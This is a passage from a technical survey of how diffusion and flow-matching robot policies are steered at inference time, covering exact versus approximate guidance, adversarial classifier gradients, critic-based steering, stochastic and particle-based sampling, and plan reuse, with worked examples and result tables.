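and exact guidance adds $-\nabla E_k(x^k)$ to the base policy's score. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, derived this formula and named $E_k$ the intermediate energy. It behaves like a soft minimum. If even a modest share of the possible outcomes has low energy, $E_k$ is low, however bad the other outcomes are.

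Estimating $E_k$ directly would mean completing the denoising many times from the same $x^k$ at every step. Rare successes dominate the average, and if one outcome in a thousand reaches the goal, 64 samples will all miss the goal 94% of the time. More samples reduce the error but never quite remove it, because the formula takes the logarithm of an average, which Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steepest Guidance* rules out an unbiased estimate from a finite number of samples.

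*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (2024) proves, with an example from cryptography, that no general method can be both fast and exact. Let the data be pairs $(s, f(s))$, where $f$ is a one-way function, easy to compute and practically impossible to invert. Generating a pair is easy, because one can choose $s$ and compute $f(s)$, but generating a pair with a prescribed value of $f(s)$ requires inverting $f$. The full proof encodes the pairs so that a small network can represent all the scores, so the difficulty lies in the steering and not in the base model. This is a worst case, and a task like reaching for a bowl doesn't resemble it, but a fast approximation still has to rely on something special about the task.

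### Three approximations in the two-bowl example

The two-bowl policy from the previous section, which reaches left nine times in ten, is simple enough to compute everything. Let the goal be the right-hand bowl, $g=+1$, with width $w=0.5$, so that $E_h(x) = 2(x-1)^2$. Add noise of standard deviation $\sigma=1$, without shrinking the action first, and suppose the noisy action is $x=0$. With this kind of noise, the score equals the clean estimate minus $x$, divided by $\sigma^2$. Exact guidance is the difference between two scores, so three steps give it:

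1. For the base policy, $x=0$ is equally far from both bowls, so the odds stay at 90 to 10. The noisy reading at 0 draws the two centres in slightly, to $\pm 1/1.04 = \pm 0.96$. The clean estimate is $0.9(-0.96) + 0.1(0.96) = -0.77$.
2. In the target distribution, the right-hand mode has 99% of the weight and is centred on 1, while the left-hand one is centred on $-0.72$. The same calculation gives an average finished action of 0.95.
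3. The exact guidance is $(0.95 + 0.77)/1^2 = 1.72$.

The base policy's own score is $-0.77$, towards the left bowl. Exact guidance changes the total to $+0.95$, towards the right one.

The crudest approximation scores the noisy action as if it were finished. At $x=0$, this gives a gradient of $-E_h$ equal to $4(1-0) = 4.00$, more than twice the correct value, because moving the noisy action by one unit usually moves the finished action by much less.

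Clean-estimate guidance accounts for this by applying the objective to the clean estimate, $E_h(\hat x^0(x))$, and differentiating through the base policy's network back to the noisy action. At $\hat x^0 = -0.77$, the gradient of $-E_h$ is $4 \times 1.77 = 7.08$. The clean estimate changes by 0.371 for each unit of change in $x$, so the guidance is $7.08 \times 0.371 = 2.63$, which is closer but still about 50% too strong.

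A third option is to train a guide on noisy actions, with the energy of the finished action as the label. Under squared error, it learns the average energy, $\mathbb{E}[E_h(x^0) \mid x^k]$. Lu and colleagues attribute this approach to Janner and colleagues' Diffuser, among others. Here it gives guidance of 1.60, which is slightly too weak. Its estimate of the energy is far off, at 7.0 against an exact value of 2.4, but only the slope of the energy matters for guidance. The average energy is never below the exact energy (Lu and colleagues print this inequality the wrong way round).

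Two more points from the same example show that the errors do not always have the same sign:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Noisy action $x$ | Exact guidance | Guide trained on average energy | Clean estimate | Noisy action scored directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.72 | 1.60 | 2.63 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.58 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 8.00 |
| 0.1 | −1 | 6.20 | 6.40 | 6.40 | 8.00 |

In the second row, the base policy has almost settled on the left bowl and gives the right one a chance of about 0.01%. The objective weights the right bowl so heavily that it still has a 10% share of the target distribution, and that share provides much of the exact push. The clean estimate is practically at the left bowl and contains almost no information about the right one, so clean-estimate guidance is now too weak. In the third row, the noise is small, only one outcome is realistic, and the clean estimate is off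 by 3%.

### How clean-estimate guidance works in practice

Clean-estimate guidance is popular because it can use any differentiable function of a finished sample and needs no training on noisy data. *FreeDoM* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), one of the best-known versions, steers image models with off-the-shelf networks for recognising faces, sketches and text. At each step, the algorithm makes an ordinary denoising update, computes the clean estimate, scores it with one of these networks, and subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the updated sample.

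This guidance worked within 100 steps on a model of human faces. On a model of ImageNet, a much more varied set of photographs, the results often had little to do with the request. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model of varied data can drift away from the objective in more directions. They also found that early clean estimates are too blurred for useful guidance and that late steps change little, so the middle steps decide most of the content. Repeating them improved the results.

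Increasing the guidance scale is a poor substitute for accurate guidance. According to *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* (2023), strong guidance moves an image away from realistic ones faster than the denoiser can correct it. The paper's method adds a second stage that searches directly for a change to the clean estimate that better meets the objective, then converts that change into a correction to the predicted noise.

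Differentiating through the base network roughly doubles the computation, so some methods skip it and use the gradient at the clean estimate directly. In the first row of the table, that would give 7.08 instead of 2.63. *TFG* (Ye, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that the skipped factor is proportional to the covariance of the possible finished actions given the noisy one. The factor therefore weakens the push along directions in which the finished action is already mostly determined, and it couples parts of the action that vary together in the data. In the paper's test on small images, guidance produced the requested category about 65% of the time with this factor and about 36% without it. Both fell well short of guides trained on noisy images.

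Averaging over several possible outcomes is another way to improve on a single clean estimate. *One step further with Monte-Carlo sampler to guide diffusion better* (2026) samples several versions of the next, slightly cleaner step and makes a clean estimate from each. This addresses a bias that is largest when the noise is high and the objective is strongly curved.

### Learning the exact quantity

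A guide can learn the intermediate energy if it is trained with the right loss. In principle, a classifier trained on noisy samples in the ordinary way, as in Dhariwal and Nichol's work, does this. It learns the probability of success given $x^k$, which is the average of the success probabilities of the finished samples and therefore exactly $h_k$. A guide like Diffuser's is approximate because it regresses on the energy, not because it trains on noisy data.

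Lu and colleagues' method, contrastive energy prediction, extends this to objectives that are not yes-or-no. The training procedure draws $K$ finished actions for the same observation, adds noise to each at the same level, and asks a network $f$ to predict from the noisy versions how the actions compare:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{-E_h(x_i^0)}}{\sum_j e^{-E_h(x_j^0)}}\;\log \frac{e^{-f(x_i^k)}}{\sum_j e^{-f(x_j^k)}}$$

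The first fraction is a soft label that gives most of the weight to the actions with the lowest energy. The second is the network's prediction of that label. The loss depends only on differences in $f$ between actions, so $f$ can be off by a constant, which disappears in the gradient. Lu and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and network capacity, a version of this loss without the first denominator gives $\nabla f = \nabla E_k$ exactly. The version here is more stable to train but has a bias that shrinks as $K$ grows.

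A dataset of demonstrations rarely contains several actions for the same observation, so Lu and colleagues had to generate the $K$ actions with the base policy. This limits the method for unfamiliar goals, because if none of the generated actions comes near the goal, the labels only rank actions that fail to reach it. Each new objective also requires training a new guide.

On the running-robot datasets, their policy averaged 86.6, compared with 75.3 for Diffuser. The best previous method reached 86.3, but only by generating 50 candidate actions and using its value estimates to choose among them. Without that selection, it scored 75.6. On AntMaze, the new policy averaged 78.3 and the next-best method 74.2. These are good results for a single guided sample, but they don't isolate the benefit of exact guidance, because the competing methods also differ in their networks, their value estimates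 and whether they plan ahead.

### How the errors add up over a run

Even a push that is only 3% too strong at one step can contribute to an error that accumulates. In *Are we really tilting?*, Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) solved the whole guided process for a base model with a single Gaussian mode and an objective that penalises squared distance from a goal. They analysed guides that estimate the average inside the logarithm from a few sampled outcomes. With one sample, such a guide gives the same average push in this setting as clean-estimate guidance, so their formulas apply to both.

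For a policy trained only on the right-hand bowl (at $+1$ with spread 0.2) and a narrow objective centred on 0 with $w=0.1$, exact guidance puts the samples around 0.20, as calculated earlier. Dandapanthula and Boffi's formula for approximate guidance puts them around $-0.28$, so the hand moves past the goal and farther from anything the demonstrators did. The spread of the samples is also too small, 0.03 instead of 0.09. Sampling more outcomes per step helps very slowly, because the shift it can produce grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of outcomes.

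For a single, round Gaussian mode, the guidance can be corrected by dividing it by $1 + v/w^2$, where $v$ is the variance of the finished action given the noisy one. In the third row of the table, $v$ is 0.008, and the correction changes 6.40 to the exact value, 6.20. Nobody knows $v$ for a real policy, so Dandapanthula and Boffi treat the spread of the mode as a setting to tune. They report that the correction also reduced over-optimised results in a large image generator.

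It does not fix the problem in the second row of the table, where the approximate guide barely changes in response to the other bowl. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove an extreme case in which two modes are equally common and the objective is a constant penalty on everything below zero. The objective's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so guidance based on sampled gradients leaves the split at 50 to 50, however large the penalty. Exact guidance would send nearly every sample to the correct mode. An objective like "the gripper is touching the cup", with no credit for coming close, has the same flat shape and needs a smoother version before its gradient is useful.

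Takakura and colleagues address the estimation problem by guiding with the gradient of the average reward, $\mathbb{E}[r(x^0) \mid x^k]$, without the exponential and the logarithm. A finite sample gives an unbiased estimate of this gradient, and they prove that following the gradient raises the expected reward. A guide trained on average energy learns the same gradient, up to a scale factor, so Takakura and colleagues deliberately choose what Lu and colleagues count as an error. As a result, the samples no longer follow the product of policy and objective.

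### Adversarial gradients

So far the objective has been a formula that is correct everywhere. Often it is a neural network trained on finished samples, and its gradient can be wrong for reasons unrelated to averages. Image classifiers can change their answer after carefully chosen changes to the input that are too small for a person to notice. The gradient that finds such a change, called an adversarial gradient, raises the classifier's score without making the image look more like the requested category.

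In *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) steered an image model towards "indigo bird" with a classifier trained on clean photographs. The classifier's loss fell to a low level both in a run that produced the bird and in one that failed. A low final energy is therefore weak evidence that steering worked, and success must be measured separately.

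A second experiment left out the diffusion model and changed a random background by following classifier gradients for 1,000 steps. The result looked recognisably like the requested bird when the classifier had been trained on noisy images, but not when it had been trained on clean ones.

They explain that training on noisy data smooths the guide. A network trained on clean data can have an arbitrarily steep loss, even if the loss never exceeds $C$. Averaging the loss over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ limits its slope to $C\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$, because small bumps cancel out. A guide trained on noisy data learns something close to this average. Clean-estimate guidance instead evaluates the unsmoothed network at a single point, which may also be unlike the network's training data. For example, if both bowls are equally likely, the clean estimate lies between them. The sampler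 also needs smaller steps to follow steep gradients accurately.

To reduce adversarial gradients, Shen and colleagues average the gradient over ten copies of the clean estimate that have been shifted, resized, recoloured or partly covered. An adversarial pattern rarely survives all of these alterations. They also adapt the step size to the size of the gradient. With both techniques, images matched their text descriptions better than FreeDoM's did, scoring 27.7 against 25.9 when measured with a different network from the one used for steering. They concede that only training can remove adversarial gradients completely.

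They also steered a language-conditioned model of human motion, using a formula for the distance to a target and to obstacles. They left out the altered copies there, since a formula causes few adversarial gradients. When the instruction was to walk backwards, the adapted step size lowered the target error from FreeDoM's 1.09 to 0.68 and the obstacle penalty from 6.63 to 1.32. Adversarial gradients probably affect robot guides that process camera images more than guides based on measured positions, but how much more is uncertain because the direct evidence comes from image generation.

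### Steering with a critic at the clean estimate

Robot learning has a common source of learned objectives in critics. A critic $Q(O, A)$ is a network that predicts how much reward the robot will eventually collect if it takes action $A$ in situation $O$. Critics learn from finished actions, so their predictions for half-denoised ones are unreliable. *QPILOTS* (2026) therefore evaluates the critic at the clean estimate. For a flow-matching policy this estimate is the current point plus the remaining time multiplied by the predicted velocity:

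$$\hat A = A^\tau + (1-\tau)\,v_\theta(A^\tau, O)$$

The simpler variant, QPILOTS-U, computes the gradient of $Q(O, \hat A)$ with respect to $A^\tau$. QPILOTS-M trains an auxiliary network that draws several possible finished actions in one pass, and uses these samples to estimate the gradient of the exact log-average. Both use ten steps and leave the first unguided, since pure noise contains no information about the outcome. Both also average ten critics and, in most tasks, subtract a penalty where the critics disagree, which guards against overrated actions.

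Both variants rescale the gradient to the length of the base velocity and multiply it by a coefficient $\alpha$ before adding it. This removes every error in strength discussed above and leaves only errors in direction. In the one-number example, all the approximations in the table would give the same push. However, rescaling also removes the guarantee of sampling from the product distribution, and it makes the push from a nearly flat critic as strong as the push from a steep one.

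The first test covered 50 simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. Training used recorded data, followed by 500,000 steps of practice. QPILOTS-U succeeded in 89% of attempts and QPILOTS-M in 90%. Three methods that guide with a critic on noisy actions reached between 58% and 67%, and the best method that fine-tunes the policy reached 85%. The scores for the other methods come from an earlier publication. The base policy also kept learning during practice, from data that the steered policy collected, so this test is stronger evidence for the choice of gradient than for steering a frozen policy. Before practice, the two variants had reached only 44% and 48%, and the best fine-tuning method 46%.

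The second test did use a frozen policy, the language-conditioned π0.5, on six simulated household tasks where it succeeded 26% of the time on average. A critic learned each task from 500,000 steps of trial and error.

| Method | Average success on the six tasks |
|---|---|
| π0.5 without steering | 26% |
| Guidance by a critic on noisy actions | 31% |
| Best of 5 unguided samples, chosen by the critic | 40% |
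| Learned choice of the starting noise | 58% |
| QPILOTS-M | 72% |
| QPILOTS-U | 76% |

The noisy-action and best-of-5 methods used the same kind of critic and training as QPILOTS, so the gap between 31% and 76% is fairly direct evidence for the clean estimate. The tasks were hard for π0.5 but may not have been new to it, because its pretraining apparently included some of the same task collection. The long practice on each task also means that the goal was not supplied only at inference time.

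The theoretically better variant did worse here. *QPILOTS* attributes this to the auxiliary network having learned from public demonstrations that only partly match π0.5's private training data. An approximation with a known bias can thus beat an unbiased formula that depends on another imperfect network. On the 50-task test, QPILOTS-M's advantage came mostly before practice, when the data covered fewer actions.

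Two further experiments show how much the results depend on the settings. Most groups of tasks worked best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.5, but one puzzle needed 2.0 and hardly ever succeeded below 1.0. The critic's training method also mattered. On one of the six household tasks, a simple method that learns from the actions the robot actually took next reached 90%, and three alternatives did worse.

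### The exact term for streaming policies

The same exact quantity appears in policies that have no separate denoising phase. A streaming policy generates one action after another while the robot moves, so the time along the generating process is also the time along the movement. For such policies, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Streaming Stochastic Interpolant Policy*, derived the optimal guidance. Their base policy is a random process with drift $b$ and noise level $\epsilon(t)$:

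$$da_t = b(a_t,t)\,dt + \sqrt{2\epsilon(t)}\,dW_t$$

The objective is a cost $J$ that adds up a running cost $c$, for instance for being near an obstacle, and a final cost $\phi$. The target makes each whole trajectory more or less likely by the factor $e^{-J}$. The derivation has three steps:

1. Define $u(a,t)$ as the base policy's average of $e^{-\text{future cost}}$, starting from action $a$ at time $t$. Costs already incurred are the same for every continuation, so they cancel.
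2. The expected value of $e^{-J}$, given everything so far, must not drift up or down on average as time passes. This condition gives an equation for $u$: $\;\partial_t u + b\cdot\nabla u + \epsilon\,\Delta u - c\,u = 0$.
3. Girsanov's theorem, a standard result on reweighting random processes, converts the factor $e^{-J}$ into a change of drift:

$$\Delta b(a,t) = 2\epsilon(t)\,\nabla_a \log u(a,t)$$

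If only the final cost counts, $-\log u$ has the same form as the intermediate energy, but with future movements in place of ways to remove the noise. The correction is zero when $\epsilon = 0$, so Jiang and colleagues added randomness to a type of policy that had been deterministic.

The average over futures is as hard to compute as before, so two approximations were tested. The first simulates a batch of short continuations (64 continuations of three steps each in the Push-T task) and differentiates the logarithm of the average of $e^{-\text{cost}}$ over them. The second trains a critic to predict that logarithm. In Push-T with eight fixed obstacles, the first succeeded in 66.7% of runs and the second in 65.7%, slightly fewer than the 68.6% for a simple rule that pushes the robot away from nearby obstacles. A critic trained on a rough measure of collision risk did best, at 74.3%, although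 that measure does not fit the additive cost that the derivation assumes.

On three simulated arm tasks with an obstacle in the usual path, the simple rule succeeded in only 14% to 35% of runs. The simulated continuations succeeded in 45% to 51%, and the collision-risk critic in 73% to 79%. An ordinary diffusion policy with gradient guidance succeeded in 51% to 71%, at least as good as the simulated continuations on every task. Looking far enough ahead to find a detour apparently mattered more than staying close to the exact formula. Many of the remaining collisions happened because the demonstrations did not contain a suitable way around the obstacle, which even a perfect estimate of $u$ would not fix.

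## Sampling methods that keep steered behaviour valid

A robot steered towards the right goal can still fail. The gradient that pulls its path towards the target may also pull it through a wall, or its hand may reach for the right block but close a centimetre to one side. Wang and colleagues studied this problem with a framework they call Inference-Time Policy Steering (ITPS). They measured alignment (how closely or how often the behaviour matches what a person asked for) separately from validity (how often it satisfies the physical demands of the task, such as avoiding walls or grasping the block). They steered three policies, none of which takes a goal as input: the block-stacking and toy-kitchen policies introduced earlier, and one trained on the paths of a point wandering between random locations in a maze.

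A person can steer these policies in several ways. Clicking on a camera image gives a target point $z$, and the objective is the average distance between that point and the positions $s_1,\dots,s_T$ along the plan. Drawing a path gives a sketch $z_1,\dots,z_T$, and the objective compares the two position by position:

$$\xi_{\text{point}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert s_t - z\rVert, \qquad \xi_{\text{sketch}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert s_t - z_t\rVert$$

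The person can also push the arm by hand. The positions from the push then replace the start of the plan, much as in inpainting.

### Six ways to use a person's input

Wang and colleagues compared six methods, which differ mainly in when the input takes effect:

- **Random sampling** draws a plan from the policy and ignores the input. It serves as the baseline.
- **Output perturbation** replaces the start of the plan with the person's correction and lets the policy continue from there.
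- **Post-hoc ranking** draws a batch of plans and keeps the one with the lowest $\xi$.
- **Biased initialisation** adds noise to the person's point or sketch and starts denoising from the result instead of from pure noise.
- **Guided diffusion** is the plain guidance of the previous sections. It adds $\beta\nabla\xi$ to the predicted noise at every step, where $\beta$ is the guidance scale.
- **Stochastic sampling** uses the same gradient but repeats each noise level several times before moving to the next.

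Random sampling, perturbation and ranking work with any policy that generates plans. The other methods need a diffusion policy. Stochastic sampling runs as follows, with $M$ passes at each noise level:

1. Draw a plan $x^K$ of pure Gaussian noise, and set $k=K$.
2. Run the frozen network on $x^k$ to predict the noise $\epsilon$, and compute the gradient $\nabla\xi(x^k)$.
3. Combine them into $\hat\epsilon = \epsilon + \beta\nabla\xi(x^k)$.
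4. On each of the first $M-1$ passes, use $\hat\epsilon$ to compute a clean estimate, add fresh noise to bring it back up to level $k$, and return to step 2.
5. On the last pass, use $\hat\epsilon$ to take an ordinary denoising step down to level $k-1$. Return to step 2 until no noise is left.

With $M=1$ this is plain guidance, and the change takes four lines of code. The maze experiment used $M=4$, so each plan needed four times as many network evaluations. FreeDoM, an image-steering method by Yu and colleagues, repeats its middle steps for a similar reason, so that the network can correct distortions from the guide on each extra pass.

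### Does plain guidance sample a sum?

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two methods to the distributions they sample. They argue that plain guidance approximately samples a weighted sum of the policy's distribution and the objective, so it produces many samples that the policy never would, while stochastic sampling approximately samples the product of the two.

The claim about the sum is wrong. Adding the gradients of two logarithms gives the gradient of the logarithm of a product. The corresponding gradient for a sum is

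$$\nabla\log(p+h) = \frac{p\,\nabla\log p + h\,\nabla\log h}{p+h}$$

This is an average whose weights depend on the densities, and a diffusion policy cannot compute its own density. Wang and colleagues cite *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) for the claim, but *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* states that adding scores cannot produce a mixture of distributions. It attributes the problem to noise, because denoising needs the score of the *noised product*, which is not the sum of the two separate scores. For guidance, this is the difference between $h$ and the exact average $h_k$ from the previous section. ITPS uses the crudest substitute for $h_k$, since it scores the noisy plan as if it were finished.

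We can use the one-number example to tell the explanations apart. Suppose the policy is trained only on the right-hand bowl, at $+1$ with spread 0.2, and the goal is at 0 with width 0.5. The product is a single cluster centred on 0.86 with a spread of 0.19. An equal sum would leave half the samples at the bowl and scatter the other half widely around 0. Plain guidance, with many small steps and fresh noise at each, gives a single cluster centred on 0.74 with a spread of 0.16, which resembles a product that has overshot towards the goal rather than a sum.

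Repetition helps for a reason that Du and colleagues set out. The distributions $p_k(x)\,h(x)$ are the wrong ones for ordinary denoising, but they do lead smoothly to the right place, because at zero noise they become exactly $p(x)\,h(x)$. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) can follow that route. It makes repeated random moves that, in the long run, visit each point in proportion to a chosen density. A simple version, Langevin sampling, needs only the gradient:

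$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla\log\big(p_k(x)\,h(x)\big) + \sqrt{2\eta}\;\zeta, \qquad \zeta\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

If the sampler makes enough of these small moves at each noise level, the samples in the example end up centred on 0.86.

Repeating an ordinary denoising step at a fixed noise level is nearly the same as a Langevin move, but the added noise is too small by a factor of $\sqrt2$. Du and colleagues point out that this makes the samples less varied. For small steps, repeating the step amounts to sampling the square of the product, so in the example the centre stays at 0.86 and the spread falls from 0.19 to 0.13. The reduced variety matters little for a robot that needs only one good plan.

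Du and colleagues found that MCMC improved samples more than spending the same computation on extra noise levels. They multiplied two learned distributions in the plane, a ring and a narrow strip, and measured how likely the samples were under the true product. The average log-likelihood was −6.5 with ordinary denoising, −2.9 with a model that used many more noise levels and as much total computation as MCMC, and 1.8 with Langevin moves at fixed noise levels. When they steered an image model with a classifier, the share of images recognised as the requested category rose from 19% with ordinary denoising to 66% with Langevin moves and 90% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a variant that gives each sample momentum.

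These samplers could take up to five times as long as normal sampling, and they failed when the two distributions did not overlap. The most accurate versions check each move and reject some, which requires the ratio of two probabilities. A network that only predicts noise cannot provide that ratio, so an existing diffusion policy must use a version without this check.

A similar gap appears when a planner joins short plans into a long one. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Visual Planning via Inference-Time Diffusion Scaling*, prove that a formula for combining neighbouring video segments, which is exact for clean segments in a chain, generally fails for noisy ones. The error is proportional to a covariance, which measures how much the two neighbours' evidence about their shared frame varies together. They instead make the clean estimates of neighbouring segments agree.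 This is an alternative to MCMC, though clean estimates have the errors described in the previous section.

### Results in the maze and the kitchen

For the maze test, Wang and colleagues trained a diffusion policy on 4 million steps of collision-free travel. They then chose 100 random starting locations and paired each with a sketch that might run through walls. Each method produced a batch of 32 plans per sketch.

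| Method | Distance to sketch, closest plan | Distance to sketch, average plan | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.27 | 0.28 | 1% |
| Post-hoc ranking | 0.16 | 0.28 | 1% |
| Output perturbation | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2% |
| Biased initialisation | 0.11 | 0.14 | 6% |
| Guided diffusion | 0.11 | 0.18 | 6% |
| Stochastic sampling | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1% |

Stochastic sampling followed the sketches most closely without adding collisions. The robot executes only one plan, so the closest plan in the batch arguably matters more than the average, and on that measure the advantage over plain guidance is only 0.01. The fall in collisions from 6% to 1% matters more. Biased initialisation did surprisingly well for a method that uses no gradient, with the same collision rate as plain guidance and a better average distance.

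The conditions for the two methods were not quite equal. Wang and colleagues used a guidance scale of 20 for plain guidance and 60 for stochastic sampling, which also used four times as many network evaluations. They did not report results for plain guidance with the same number of evaluations. Du and colleagues' two-dimensional test suggests that extra noise levels would not have closed the gap, but a larger batch for ranking might have narrowed it.

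They repeated the first three methods with an action chunking transformer, a different type of policy that gave nearly the same plan every time. Ranking changed nothing because the plans were so similar, and perturbing the output raised collisions from 16% to 35%. Ranking would presumably help as little with a diffusion policy whose modes had collapsed in training.

In the kitchen, a person saw which skill the robot was about to perform and asked for a different one by clicking on the camera image or pushing the arm. To be valid, the robot's actions also had to follow a possible order, because the bowl cannot go into the microwave before the door is open.

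| Method | Aligned | Valid | Aligned and valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 38% | 90% | 34% |
| Guided diffusion | 37% | 82% | 32% |
| Stochastic sampling | 71% | 73% | 55% |
| Output perturbation (pushing the arm) | 89% | 37% | 30% |

Only stochastic sampling improved the last column, which is the one a user would care about. Pushing the arm almost always changed what the robot was trying to do, but left the arm in positions from which the policy could rarely finish. Among attempts that switched to the requested skill, 77% succeeded with stochastic sampling and 34% after a push.

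In this test, plain guidance produced alignment no better than chance. Wang and colleagues set its scale to 5, against 100 for stochastic sampling, because stronger plain guidance produced incoherent motions without improving alignment. This is a reasonable baseline, but it means the table compares stochastic sampling with an almost unsteered policy. The real advantage of stochastic sampling is that it tolerates a much larger guidance scale.

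### Stopping guidance early

The block-stacking experiment tested a remedy that needs less computation. A person in virtual reality watched the policy's proposed movements and drew a path to the block they wanted next. Wang and colleagues compared ranking, guidance at all 100 noise levels, and guidance that stopped halfway, leaving the last 50 levels to the policy alone.

| Method | Aligned | Valid | Aligned and valid |
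|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc ranking | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Guidance throughout | 86% | 15% | 15% |
| Guidance stopped halfway | 83% | 84% | 67% |

Stopping the guidance halfway lowered alignment by 3 points and raised validity by 69 points. With guidance throughout, the arm followed the curve of the person's sketch. When guidance stopped halfway, the arm reached the same block in a straight line, which is how the planner that produced the training data moves it.

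In the one-number example, the policy is still trained only on the right-hand bowl and the goal is still 0, but guidance is now very strong, with $w=0.1$. If guidance runs to the end, the samples centre on 0.17. If it stops when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the remaining unguided steps shrink the displacement from the bowl to $0.04/(0.04+0.25)$ of its size, about 14%, and the samples finish around 0.87. In the version with two bowls, the noisy clusters are nearly four standard deviations apart at that point, so the choice between bowls is mostly settled. Stopping guidance early therefore preserves its influence on which behaviour the robot performs while removing most of its influence on how the robot performs it.

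ITPS probably makes late guidance more harmful than it has to be, because Wang and colleagues use the same $\beta$ at every noise level and leave out the factor $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}$ from the standard update. The guide's strength relative to the score is therefore $\beta/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}$, which rises from about $\beta$ at the start of sampling to $10\beta$ when $\bar\alpha_k$ reaches 0.99. The strength of the full guidance is also unclear, because the scale is 25 in the text but 100 in the table.

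Early stopping suits choices between learned behaviours, such as which block to pick up. It works poorly for precise adjustments, such as placing the hand 2 centimetres further left, because the unguided steps will undo them. Wang and colleagues did not try early stopping in the maze or the kitchen, or stochastic sampling on the blocks, so there is no direct comparison of the two remedies.

### Selecting samples instead of pushing them

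Ranking never changes a sample, which is why every ranked block movement in the table above was valid. Ranking can also use pass-or-fail objectives that have no useful gradient.

Ranking takes more computation because it requires several samples per decision. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026) describes ranking five action chunks at a time from a language-conditioned policy, π0, at 15 decisions per second. Scoring the chunks took less than a millisecond, but the computation needed to generate them grew in proportion to their number. A graphics processor can generate several chunks in parallel, so the delay need not grow as fast. Ranking works poorly when good samples are scarce. Du and Song report that sampling methods struggle with behaviours the base policy rarely produces, and *VLS* (2026) calls selection among candidates inefficient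 when the constraints are fine-grained.

Ranking also wastes effort, since it finishes every sample, including those that were clearly going wrong halfway through. Feynman–Kac steering avoids some of this waste by selecting during denoising. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, describe the general method, which tracks a population of samples called particles:

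1. Start $N$ particles from independent noise.
2. Denoise all of them with the frozen model, without any guidance, until the next checkpoint.
3. Compute each particle's clean estimate and score it with the objective.
4. Turn the scores into weights, and draw $N$ particles from the population in proportion to those weights. Promising particles may appear several times and poor ones tend to disappear.
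5. Continue from step 2 until the noise is gone, then use the particle with the best final score.

The functions that assign the weights are called potentials. Along any particle's path, they have to multiply to the weight that the finished sample deserves under the product distribution:

$$\prod_k G_k = e^{-E_h(x^0)}$$

As the number of particles grows, the population then converges to the product even if the scores at the checkpoints are poor, though poor scores mean that more particles are needed. Setting every potential except the last to 1 gives a special case that selects only among finished samples, which is closely related to ranking.

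One common potential rewards particles for improving their score since the previous checkpoint. Another uses each particle's best score so far. *Potential-Guided Particle Steering for Negation-Constrained Dexterous Grasping* (2026) adopts the second for robot hands because a single misleading clean estimate affects it less. Singhal and colleagues found that this potential made images follow their descriptions more closely but made the surviving particles more alike.

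Copies of a particle are useful only if they later diverge. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026), which applies the method to models of protein structure, therefore resamples only at steps where the sampler adds noise. Flow-matching policies normally add no noise after the start, so copies made later would stay identical. *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025) extends the method to flow matching. One way to add the missing randomness is to replace the deterministic flow with a random process that has the same distribution at every moment.

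Singhal and colleagues' timings show that steering by selection can be faster than steering by gradients. They steered an image model with a network that predicts human preferences and measured success with a separate test of whether each image matched its description.

| Method | Images matching their description | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One unguided sample | 0.44 | 2.4 s |
| Gradient guidance | 0.45 | 20 s |
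| Feynman–Kac steering, 4 particles | 0.54 | 8.1 s |
| Both together | 0.56 | 55 s |

Picking the best of four finished samples reached 0.52, so most of the gain came from having several samples and a smaller part from resampling them during generation. Computing the gradient took a lot of compute because it had to pass through large image networks. A distance formula for a robot arm would need far less, so the methods could well rank differently by speed there.

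*Learning to Assist* (2026) applies the same resampling technique to a language-conditioned robot that works alongside a person and tends to move before the person is ready. Resampling favours cautious action chunks until the robot observes the signal to move.

### Keeping good plans from one decision to the next

A robot that replans every few steps discards its population of plans each time, so it may lose a good route and have to find it again. *P3* (Simsir, Fardinfar and Oguz, 2026) keeps the population instead. After each action, it shifts every plan forward by one step, adds a moderate amount of noise, and denoises the plan again with the new observation.

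The test had a robot cross a field of pillars with four forbidden regions that were absent from the training data. Each method below used 16 plans, and success meant reaching the far side without entering a forbidden region.

| Method | Plans redrawn at every decision | Plans kept |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best finished plan | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Resampling during denoising | 0.48 | 0.99 |

Without steering, the policy never succeeded. Keeping the plans helped much more than resampling, partly because each plan covered only eight steps, too few to span the forbidden regions. A method that projected a single plan onto the allowed region at each decision succeeded 46% of the time. It switched sides 12.4 times per run, compared with 7.7 for P3, although action chunks were meant to prevent this switching between modes.

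Reusing plans also saves time because the algorithm can skip the noisiest levels. A simpler version of P3 that adds no new plans during sampling succeeded 90% of the time and took 65 milliseconds per decision, compared with 112 for resampling from scratch. The benefit of reuse depends on how hard a good route is to find. In three easier layouts of the same task, success rates with and without reused plans differed by at most 3 percentage points. In a maze whose only permitted route was a detour that the policy rarely took, P3 succeeded only 21% of the time, while resampling from scratch never succeeded.

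### Which part of the trade-off a better sampler removes

Raising the guidance scale generally improves alignment with the goal but reduces the validity of the behaviour. How much validity is lost for a given gain in alignment depends on why the guided behaviour fails, and the sampler is only one possible cause.

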